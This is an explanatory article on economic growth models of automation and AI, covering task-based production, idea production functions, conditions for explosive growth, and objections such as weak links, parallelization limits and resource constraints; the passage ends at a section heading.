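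The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that, unless the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1, an economy can grow steadily with constant income shares only if technological progress has the same effect as adding workers. Growth fades in Nordhaus's model when the elasticity is below 1. Aghion and colleagues also use an elasticity below 1, but they get steady growth because automation has this effect in their model.

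### Nearly full automation with a capital share of a third

They show this with a simulation in which machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, so the number of human tasks shrinks exponentially. Effective labour then grows at the rate θ/(1 − σ), which Aghion and colleagues set at 2% a year. With an elasticity σ of 0.5, this requires automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year. The table shows such an economy from the first machine onward, with a saving rate of 21%, depreciation of 5% and initial capital worth three years of output.

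| Year | Automated share | Capital share | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 86% | 25% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 30% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 33% | 2.0% |

After 500 years, people do less than 1% of tasks but still earn two thirds of all income, because everything that can be automated has become so cheap that most spending goes on the few things only people can do. The whole workforce works on those few tasks, and the wage keeps rising with output.

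The one-third capital share results from the numbers chosen. In the long run, the share is (s/(g + δ))^ρ, where s is the saving rate, g is now the growth rate of output and δ is depreciation. The numbers above give 3^(−1), or 33%. An elasticity of 0.3 would give 8%, and 0.7 would give 62%.

The result also needs several special conditions. People must always have some tasks left, however few. Machines must not take over those tasks too quickly, a limit that Aghion and colleagues credit to Restrepo. With the saving and depreciation rates above, the limit is about 8% of the remaining tasks a year, a rate that would halve them in under nine years. If automation is faster than that, capital becomes the scarce input. Its share of income approaches 100%, and output grows at 16% a year, not far below Nordhaus's threshold.

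The hardest condition to accept is that automation must be the only kind of progress. Machines can take over new tasks but can't get better at the ones they already do, so tractors, for example, could never improve. If technology also improves in general, growth and the capital share usually can't both stay constant. Aghion and colleagues work out a case in which automation happens at exactly the rate that keeps the capital share constant. Output then grows at the rate of general technology plus β times the growth of capital, so growth speeds up as β rises, much as in Zeira's model.

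The simulation also does not match the twentieth century very well. In the simulation's second century, the capital share almost doubles, and it becomes roughly constant only when machines do about 95% of tasks. The simulation could therefore explain a steady capital share since 1900 only if automation was nearly complete by 1900. Aghion and colleagues did not measure the share of tasks that was automated.

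They tried another simulation in which thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years without any, while general technology improves by 0.4% a year. At one point it produces a high capital share and slow growth, like the United States in the 2010s. But they admit that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model is right. Their data on industrial robots add little support. Between 2004 and 2014, there was no clear relation between how many robots American industries installed and how their capital shares changed. Carmakers bought more than half of all new robots in 2014, so most other industries had too few for much of an effect to be visible.

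### Testing the model on American data

A better test came in March 2026, when Charles Jones returned to the question with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023 to estimate how B and C had changed. The term for labour grew by 2.3% a year, while the term for capital fell by 1.0% a year. This is hard to explain if technology simply makes better machines, but the 2017 model predicts it when automation spreads capital over more tasks.

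The capital term also fell in retail and software, but it rose by 2.6% a year in farming and 9.5% in computer manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti suggest that machines in the last two industries may have improved fast enough to outweigh the effect of spreading capital over more tasks. They also assume competitive markets, so their estimates are wrong if some of what they count as capital income is profit from market power. When the capital share is steady, a falling capital term implies that capital has grown faster than output, but Nordhaus found that it had grown more slowly. The two results probably differ because official productivity data give more weight to short-lived equipment such as computers than ordinary measures of the capital stock do.

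Computers are a good example of complementary tasks. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet computer owners' share of business income rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to about 3.0%. For their main calculations, Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, in line with a survey of published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour.

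Such a low elasticity makes it harder to combine the two answers to the original puzzle. If tasks are complements, an additional task can also hold up production, so inventing it may reduce output. In Nakamura and Zeira's model, which also includes new tasks, firms want them only if the elasticity is above 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this difficulty because their new tasks replace old ones. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and let people invent new ways of doing them. For instance, farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor.

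Jones and Tonetti also change the account of where growth comes from. A firm gains almost nothing at the moment it switches to a machine, because it switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do at their own tasks. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost, even if existing machines had kept improving. The 87% is much less certain than the fall in the capital term, because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement".

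If they are right, the 2017 simulation leaves out the main source of past growth, because its machines never improve. Its central result still holds, because even rapidly improving machines add little to output while people do tasks that nothing else can replace.

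## When does automation make growth explode?

In the task model, growth stays steady as long as people still do some tasks essential to production. In the same 2017 paper, Aghion and colleagues asked what would happen if machines took over every task, or did research as well as production, and worked through four examples of a growth explosion. Most of these depend on where new technology comes from, which the task model of goods production does not specify.

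### How researchers produce ideas

An idea production function gives the rate of new technology from researchers, machines and existing knowledge. A simple version without machines is

dA/dt = A^φ × S

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises in a year and S is the number of researchers. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects research. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, S/A^(1−φ).

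If φ is 1, as in a model that Paul Romer published in 1990, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and doubling their number doubles growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction does not fit the record of industrial countries. They employ far more researchers than they did a century ago, but their technology does not improve much faster. He therefore let φ be below 1. Growth is then steady only if S rises as fast as A^(1−φ), so

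growth rate of technology = growth rate of S / (1 − φ)

The number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, so long-run growth depends on population growth. Hiring more researchers makes a country richer but raises its growth rate only temporarily.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that technology grows about a third as fast as the research effort behind it. If twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, φ is about −2. Each time technology doubles, a researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, and it takes eight times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate.

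The data also fit another explanation, in which extra researchers add very little because experiments have to be done in sequence. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom's method cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters for AI because millions of automated researchers would help if researchers are scarce, but much less if experiments limit the pace of research.

### Automating part of research

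Aghion and colleagues treat research as a set of tasks, just as they treat production. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = A^φ × F(B × K, C × S)

K is the capital used in research. As in goods production, automation raises C, the effectiveness of each researcher, and lowers B, the effectiveness of each unit of capital. Because the elasticity between research tasks is below 1, the supply of researchers limits research progress once capital is plentiful, and dA/dt is roughly proportional to A^φ × C × S.

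Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines go from doing 50% of research tasks to doing 65%. Each researcher then becomes about twice as productive, and technology initially improves twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find as technology improves, so growth returns to its old rate. With φ at −2, technology ends up 26% above its old path. A single round of automation therefore permanently raises the level of technology but not its growth rate, unless φ is 1.

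Growth can stay higher if automation continues. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, C grows at a constant rate, and

growth rate of technology = (growth rate of C + growth rate of S) / (1 − φ)

With φ at one half and researchers increasing by 1% a year, technology grows 2% a year without automation. If machines also take over 0.25% of the remaining tasks each year, C grows 0.5% a year and technology grows 3%. With a fixed number of researchers, technology would still grow 1% a year, because the same people would concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Automation raises the growth rate in both cases, but the rate stays constant over time.

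This formula requires capital per researcher to grow faster than C. It always does if φ is positive, but if ideas quickly get harder to find, capital can become the scarce input instead. The model also assumes that automation happens at a fixed rate, without explaining why. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a review commissioned by The Unjournal, Trammell (2023) objects that automation presumably results from better technology. Modelling it that way makes growth explode for some parameter values.

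Aghion and colleagues set the elasticity below 1 partly because, above 1, machines can replace researchers so easily that saving alone is enough to make incomes infinite at a finite date, even if nobody automates any more tasks.

### All goods production automated

The simplest explosion comes from automating production completely. Once machines can do every task, labour drops out of the production function and output is A × K. With technology growing at the rate g, and with s and δ again standing for the saving rate and depreciation,

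growth rate of output = g + sA − δ

Nordhaus's economy only approaches this equation as its capital share nears 100%. Here it applies as soon as machines take over the last task.

Suppose capital is worth three years of output on that day, so A is one third. With saving of 20%, depreciation of 5% and technology growing 2% a year, output grows by 3.7% a year at first. Growth rises to about 10% after 35 years and 24% after 70, and it keeps rising, which makes this a Type I explosion.

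Trammell adds that technology doesn't need to grow at a constant rate. With a fixed number of researchers and Jones's idea production function, technology improves ever more slowly but without limit, so output growth still rises without limit. But this can take a very long time. If φ is −2 and technology initially grows 2% a year, it takes 117 years to double and more than 900 to double again. With the same saving and depreciation as before, output growth reaches 20% after about 860 years.

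### All research automated

In the second example, people still make all the goods, so output is A × L, but machines do all the research. New ideas then depend on capital instead of researchers:

dA/dt = K × A^φ

Better technology raises output, people save part of the extra output as capital, and the capital produces more technology. Aghion and colleagues first simplify this loop by putting A in place of K, which gives dA/dt = A^(1+φ). If A₀ is the starting level of technology and φ isn't zero, the solution is

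1/A^φ = 1/A₀^φ − φt

If φ is positive, the right-hand side falls linearly with t and reaches zero at t = 1/(φA₀^φ). A becomes infinite at that date, so this is a Type II explosion.

For example, if φ is one half and the starting growth rate, A₀^φ, is 2% a year, the date is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years away.

| Year | Technology (start = 1) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% |
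| 90 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |

Restoring capital to the model delays the explosion, because new ideas must first raise output and saving, which then fund more research. With φ still at one half and no depreciation, if technology starts out growing 2% a year and capital 1.5%, output becomes infinite after 200 years instead of 100.

To prove that the explosion still happens, Aghion and colleagues multiply the growth rates of technology and capital together. With suitable units and no depreciation, the product is A^φ. Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so its growth rate exceeds the square root of the product, A^(φ/2). Even growth at that rate would make A infinite at a finite date, by the solution above.

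All of this requires φ to be positive. If φ is −2, automating research does not make growth explode as long as goods production needs people. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Technology could improve quickly for a while as more capital went into research, but its growth would slow again. The faster growth could become permanent if automated researchers used that time to work out how to automate production too.

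### What an infinite value means

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Solow took such infinities as evidence against the models that produce them, but Trammell thinks such objections "miss the point", because steady growth can't last forever either. An economy that grew 3% a year for 10,000 years would multiply its output by a number with 129 digits, yet economists use models with steady growth all the time. Trammell treats the two types of explosion as a guide to when AI should speed up growth and how dramatically.

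The infinite value suggests that the equations must stop applying before that date. In the table above, technology has already improved a hundredfold ten years before the end, and some limit that the model leaves out could take effect then or much earlier. The model implies that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equations stops it, but it doesn't specify what that limit is or how rich people would be when they reached it.

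### Partial automation of goods and research

The third example is the most surprising, because output can become infinite even though people still do some of the tasks in both production and research. It assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between tasks, as Zeira did. With a fixed population, the model is

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β × S^λ × A^φ

and people save a constant fraction of output. The symbols are:

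- σ, the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1% (it is not the elasticity of substitution here)
- α, the automated share of tasks in goods production
- β, the automated share of tasks in research
- φ, the effect of existing knowledge on research, as before
- λ, the returns to adding researchers, which do not affect the result because their number is fixed.

Trammell and Korinek give a quick way to find the threshold. Suppose capital stays proportional to output. Then K is proportional to A^σ × K^α, and solving for K makes it proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). Substituting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

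A^(σβ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

If the exponent is positive, better technology makes technology grow faster, and the economy explodes. This happens when

γ = σβ / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

γ measures the strength of the loop between capital and ideas. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by σ/(1 − α) per cent, because extra output leads to more saving. A 1% rise in capital eventually raises technology by β/(1 − φ) per cent. If γ is one half, a 1% improvement leads to a further half per cent, then a quarter, and the effect dies out. If γ is 1.5, each round is bigger than the one before. At exactly 1, the economy grows at a steady rate in the long run.

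Aghion and colleagues consider the case where α, β and φ are all one half. γ is then 2σ, so growth explodes if σ is above one half, even though people still do half of all tasks. If σ is 1, lowering φ to −2 reduces γ from 2 to one third, and the feedback dies out.

The table shows how much of goods production machines would have to do for growth to explode when σ is 1.

| Automated share of research | Needed share of goods production if φ is ½ | Needed share if φ is −2 |
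|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | more than 67% |
| 50% | any share above zero | more than 83% |
| 25% | more than 50% | more than 92% |
| 10% | more than 80% | more than 97% |

If φ is −2 and α equals today's capital share of about a third, γ would be only one half even if research were completely automated.

As α approaches 100%, γ rises without limit, however small β is and however negative φ is. So the model always produces a Type II explosion if machines can do everything in both production and research. Trammell thinks this "could have been the paper's headline result" and complains that Aghion and colleagues don't quite state it. The result also explains why Bloom's estimate weighs much more heavily against an explosion from automated research alone than against one from general automation. The growing difficulty of finding ideas can stop the loop only while production still depends on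 a fixed number of workers.

An economy that has crossed the threshold can still be centuries or millennia from the explosion. Suppose α, β and φ are again one half, there is no depreciation, and output starts out growing 3.5% a year on the path that leads to infinity. If σ is 1, γ is 2 and output becomes infinite in 200 years. If σ is 0.51, γ is 1.02 and it takes about 5,800 years.

The elasticity of 1 is the weakest assumption in this example. The evidence discussed earlier suggests that the elasticity is below 1. In that case, growth doesn't explode as long as people keep a fixed share of the tasks, however small, in both production and research.

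### The wrong proof and its replacements

The threshold is correct, but the proof that Aghion and colleagues published is not. The quick derivation above isn't a proof either, because it assumes that capital stays proportional to output. Near an explosion, output accelerates too fast for saving to keep capital in proportion.

The published proof starts like the one for automated research, by multiplying the growth rates of capital and technology. It then replaces K with A step by step to find a lower bound on technology's growth rate. In the last step, Aghion and colleagues collect the exponents and conclude that the square of the growth rate exceeds A^(γ−1), which would be enough for an explosion.

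But the exponents add up to σ + α + β + φ − 3, not γ − 1. When α, β and φ are each one half and σ is 1, the sum is −½, whereas γ − 1 is 1. The minimum therefore shrinks as technology improves, so it can't show that growth explodes.

Charles Jones wrote "This last step is wrong" beside the line in his annotated copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues. He thanks Philip Trammell for pointing out the mistake and providing a correct proof. Trammell says in his review that none of the errors found in the chapter so far overturn its central conclusions.

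The annotated copy also links to a later proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) explains that he had long suspected there was a cleaner argument than Trammell's and used the problem to test AI models. On 13 December 2025, ChatGPT produced a proof that he called elegant and wished he had found himself in 2017.

The main idea is to measure capital and technology on different scales, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Without depreciation, and apart from constants, the model becomes

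dk/dt = a^n, where n = σ/(1 − φ)

da/dt = k^m, where m = β/(1 − α)

Multiplying n by m gives γ. The rest of the argument can be shortened by dividing one equation by the other, which gives k^m × dk = a^n × da. Integrating both sides shows that k eventually rises in proportion to a^((n+1)/(m+1)), so da/dt becomes proportional to a raised to the power

m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

As in the example of automated research, a becomes infinite at a finite date if this power is above 1. This happens when mn + m > m + 1, that is, when γ > 1. ChatGPT addresses depreciation only in a remark in its proof, where it argues that depreciation cannot stop the explosion because it grows in proportion to k, while the force driving k upwards eventually grows faster.

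### A self-improving intelligence

The fourth example comes closest to the usual story of a technological singularity, in which an AI improves itself and only then transforms the economy. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let productivity in cognitive tasks, which stands for intelligence, follow

dA_c/dt = A_c^(1+ω)

This is the simplified equation for automated research with ω in place of φ. If ω is positive, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. But the example assumes that ω is positive without explaining why an AI would find each further improvement easy enough to keep accelerating.

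Infinite intelligence would not necessarily produce infinite output, because people or machines would still have to grow food, move goods and put up buildings. Suppose half of all tasks are physical, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and productivity in physical tasks stays the same. If cognitive work becomes unlimited and free, output doubles. If all the workers and machines that did cognitive work can move to physical tasks, output doubles again, making people four times as rich without causing a growth explosion.

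For output to explode, the intelligence also has to find ways to make physical work more productive. Aghion and colleagues describe this with

dA_p/dt = A_c^ν × F(K, L)

where A_p is productivity in physical tasks and ν measures how much intelligence helps to improve it. (They write γ for this exponent, but it has nothing to do with the threshold above.) They consider it clear that if ν is positive, physical productivity explodes along with intelligence.

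The size of ν matters more than this suggests. Suppose ω is 1, capital and labour are constant, and both kinds of productivity start at 1, with intelligence initially growing 2% a year and physical productivity 1%. Intelligence then becomes infinite after 50 years. If ν is 1, physical productivity does too. If ν is one half, the growth rate of physical productivity still becomes infinite at that date, but its level only doubles. An intelligence explosion could therefore be nearly complete before it had much effect on physical production. Aghion and colleagues also allow for a fixed maximum on physical productivity, beyond which more intelligence cannot raise it.

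## What could prevent a growth explosion?

An economy crosses the explosion threshold when machines do enough of the work in production and research that each round of progress leads to a bigger one. Since 2017 economists have argued about what could break this loop, and most have considered outcomes less extreme than infinite output. In his 2021 report, Davidson asked whether AI could make world product grow by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. Later writers defined "explosive growth" by that figure.

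Davidson reviewed existing growth models to see what happens when capital can substitute for labour. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), he tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They gave about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, but warned against much confidence in that estimate.

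### Tasks that machines cannot do

When tasks are complements, the ones people still have to do limit how much the economy can produce. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. In their production function, an economy with infinite amounts of every task but one produces only as much as that last task allows. They credit the idea partly to Michael Kremer, whose population model was discussed earlier. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal.

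The modest effect of ever cheaper computers, described earlier, is the best evidence for weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

How tightly a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, each with one unit of input, and output is 1. Then 90% of the tasks become free, so that everyone can have as much of them as they like, and the other 10% don't change. In the CES function, ρ is negative when tasks are complements, so the free tasks drop out of the sum and

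Y = (0.1 × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 0.1^(1/ρ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises tenfold. If all the workers and machines that used to do the free tasks move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much input, and output rises tenfold again.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if inputs stay where they are | Output if all inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 |
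| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | about 215 | about 2,150 |

The bottleneck caps output, but the cap can be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu use the 100-fold case to argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if people keep a tenth of all tasks. A 100-fold rise over ten years is growth of 58% a year, and the rise would have to take almost 18 years for average growth to stay below 30%. Even with the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, output rises 27-fold.

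These figures overstate the gains from automation, because even automated tasks use resources. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can't rise more than tenfold, even with full automation. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as a human brain. The world has about that many human researchers, but more than three billion workers. If computing capacity keeps doubling every ten months, matching the whole workforce would take about seven more years.

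The example also shows that most of the gain comes late. With an elasticity of 0.5 and inputs that can move, freeing half of all tasks raises output fourfold, freeing 90% raises it 100-fold, and freeing 99% raises it 10,000-fold. If 1% of the original tasks became free each year, growth would be 2% at first, 4% with half the tasks left and 20% with a tenth left. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues described earlier, machines instead took over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, and growth stayed near 2% for centuries. Growth therefore depends heavily on whether the last tasks are about as easy to automate as the first or get steadily harder.

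Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to automate the last tasks fairly soon after the others. At the widest plausible gap they found in the literature, training AI that can do everything would take ten billion times as much computation as training AI that noticeably affects the economy. They thought better chips and software would close even that gap within 30 to 40 years. But computation may not be the obstacle, for instance if robots need years of practice in real kitchens and on building sites.

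People may also keep doing some tasks that machines could do, because the law requires it or because nobody trusts the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might not happen if people had to keep a quarter of tasks and the elasticity were one third. By their formula, output would then rise only eightfold. They doubt that regulation could hold for decades against such large gains, and cite England's attempt to stop exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated it, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. Competing governments would have a similar reason to allow AI, though England was trying to keep a technology for itself rather than make it safe.

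### Ideas that get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. American research effort therefore has to double every 13 years, growing by more than 5% a year, just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. They found a similar decline in every industry and product they examined.

When research effort rises by 1%, technology eventually improves by r%. If machines do all research, the threshold described earlier requires r to exceed the share of production tasks that people still do. Bloom's figure for r in the whole economy is about 0.32, so machines would also have to do more than 68% of production tasks.

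Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same number by a different route. They suppose that machines can do all work, and ask how strongly output must respond to an increase in every input that people can accumulate for growth to accelerate. The exponent has to be at least 0.68, so doubling those inputs must raise output by at least 60%. They think the true response is well above that. If so, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

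Trammell and Korinek draw a similar distinction, in the latest revision of their synthesis (September 2025), between automating production, which greatly speeds up growth under almost any standard assumptions, and automating only research, which might not. But they give reasons why Bloom's figure may be too low for machines.

As more people became researchers, their average ability fell. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu correct for this and estimate r at about 0.6. The correction seems appropriate for AI because companies can copy their best system. It lowers the share of production that must be automated for a growth explosion from 68% to 40%, which isn't far from capital's present share of income.

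The value of r also varies enormously between industries. Chips have improved about five times as fast as the number of people working on them has grown, so r would be about 5 if the industry had not benefited from research elsewhere. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find that AI software also probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. If r is above 1, software research can accelerate by itself, even with a fixed stock of chips. They think the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far better ones within months.

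These estimates are probably too high, because some of each industry's progress depended on inputs from outside it. Chipmakers use lasers, chemicals and design software that others improved, and AI software has improved while companies were buying far more computing power for experiments. If those other inputs stopped growing, r would turn out lower. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that AI may need information from real economic activity to keep improving. If so, even a very large number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply that information.

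### Research that has to happen in sequence

A large workforce helps only if its members can work at the same time. Suppose a project involves nine months of work that people can divide up and three months of experiments that each depend on the one before. The project takes at least three months no matter how many researchers join, so progress speeds up fourfold at most until someone finds a faster way to experiment.

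Standard models put no ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Doubling the number of researchers speeds it up by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible, since no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

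He proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", meaning the tools that let them divide their work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a production line is an example, because engineers can test many changes to the line at once. The outcome then depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research grows, growth explodes as in the standard models.
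- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, only later.
- If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Economists can't tell from past growth which case applies, because there have usually been more ways to use researchers than researchers. Machines should be easier to coordinate than people, since each copy starts with the same knowledge and can read every other copy's notes. But the copies also share blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

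He still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, but says almost nobody has studied this parameter. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

Theories of growth disagree on the same point. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that if a shortage of researchers is what limits growth, relieving it would speed up growth dramatically. In the rival theory mentioned earlier, adding researchers raises growth only towards a fixed maximum.

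### Machines that improve slowly

Jones and Tonetti built weak links into a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. New ideas make more automation profitable, which in turn produces more ideas. They first assumed that AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. In that case, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

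In the other scenario, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. Incomes then become infinite around 2060. Even here the explosion takes more than thirty years, because machines must first take over the last human tasks.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes the faster scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, and expects automation to come sooner and raise growth to at least 30% by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes much lower figures from a version of the paper available in early March: output 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion that might become detectable after 2100. He attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to their views on weak links.

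But the elasticity alone doesn't explain that gap, because even at 0.3, freeing nine tenths of tasks multiplies output by 27. Growth stays so low in the first scenario because machines take a long time to reach the remaining tasks and to become good at them. Jones and Tonetti take that pace from history, which is reasonable if AI resembles earlier machines, but history is much less informative if a single system can learn most office jobs at once.

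Estimates for the near term are lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 calculation by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total. Trammell and Korinek note that such work tends to cover production but not research, where AI could have its largest effect. The explosive scenarios would also produce a small gain in the first decade if most of the benefit comes when the last tasks are automated.

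### Land, energy and time to build

Even very capable machines couldn't increase some inputs, such as land and sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and that buildings and towns cover 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land grew in proportion to output, the economy could expand about 67-fold before covering all the habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30% growth a year. On these figures, physical limits would end explosive growth fairly quickly but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

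Trammell and Korinek show why natural resources matter so little at first when their share of income is small. Suppose resources always account for 5% of income and machines do everything else. Output then grows at the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% for the same improvement when capital's share is a third.

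If resources are complements to other inputs, their share rises as machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek expect growth to keep accelerating until that share passes a threshold, which is about 32% using Bloom's estimate of r. The share is now below 5% and shows no clear upward trend. But studies find that other inputs replace energy poorly in the short run and much better over longer periods. An economy that doubles every two or three years has little time for that adjustment, so its resource share could rise much faster than past data suggest.

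Factories and power stations also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that such delays don't prevent explosive growth if the world can expand its physical capital by 30% a year. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks of around 15%, so they see 30% as only double the record. China, however, was copying factories that already existed elsewhere and selling much of their output to richer countries, which the world economy as a whole can't do.

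### Inventors who are soon displaced

A firm invests in a new product because it expects to sell it at a profit until someone invents a better one. If inventions arrive faster, each one is profitable for less time. In models of "creative destruction", a term from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, this can limit growth even when research is easy.

Suppose an invention costs $10 million and earns $2 million a year. Ignoring interest, it has to stay ahead of rivals for five years to break even. If AI helps rivals overtake it after two years, it earns only $4 million, so nobody would fund it.

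Faster innovation could leave each invention too little time to recover its cost before the next one replaces it, but AI would also make inventions cheaper. If an invention costs $10 million and brings in $2 million a year, it needs five years of sales to recover its cost. If AI cut that cost to $1 million, six months would be enough, and inventions could arrive ten times as often. The objection is therefore strongest when part of the cost can't fall. If $5 million of the original cost is work that only people can do, an invention must last at least two and a half years, so the pace can at most double.

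In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Aghion and colleagues show that AI can slow growth or even stop it. In their example, innovation takes two steps, and AI speeds up only one of them. People who invest in the other step are displaced sooner, but their research doesn't get any cheaper, so they invest less.

This is a possibility, not an estimate, and Trammell and Korinek list the effect of automated research in such models as ambiguous. They do strengthen the objection by noting that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research and still don't explode, because the reward for inventing limits growth.

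Governments could offset the problem with longer patents or by paying for research directly, as they already do for much of science. Profits also grow with the economy, so a short period of sales can be worth more in a larger market. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave their employer to found a competitor.

### Hammond's case against the models

Samuel Hammond rejects the whole approach in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu. He argues that their results follow trivially from knife-edge assumptions. Once machines replace workers, output depends on capital alone:

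Y = A × K^α

This is Solow's old complaint about models with constant technology, in which the outcome depends on whether α is slightly below or slightly above 1. Economists cannot measure α precisely enough to tell which it is.

The complaint is weak against Erdil and Besiroglu's model, however, because technology in it isn't constant. More output funds more research, so growth explodes at any α above 0.68, while steady growth requires an exact value.

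They also have an argument that needs no technological progress at all. If companies can build AI workers, the workforce grows with investment. With a saving rate s, and ignoring wear and tear, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

One estimate puts the cost of hardware that matches a human brain at about $15,000, which would make saving 20% of output enough for a growth explosion. But this assumes that a brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. The estimate allows for ten times that number, in which case people would have to save everything they produced. It also leaves out robot bodies, at a time when an industrial robot cost around $100,000. Cheaper computers and robots would reduce the saving required.

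Hammond's better objections concern whether such formulas apply to a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive the more pizza it makes, but people get tired of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. If every new product needs its own research, extra researchers spread out over more products and growth doesn't speed up. That would help explain the steady growth of the twentieth century. It would restrain growth from AI only if new products could absorb a supply of researchers that doubles every year or so.

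He also doubts that people could consume so much, since even the rich have only 24 hours in a day. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the wealthiest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new kind of product. Limits on consumption might therefore end an explosion, but they are too distant to rule one out.

Hammond's most basic worry is that r won't stay at 0.32 when the number of researchers rises far beyond anything in the data. He expects it to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Nobody can refute this with existing data, because they come from decades when research effort grew by a few per cent a year. He expects AI to speed up growth for a limited time, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

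### Research in linked sectors

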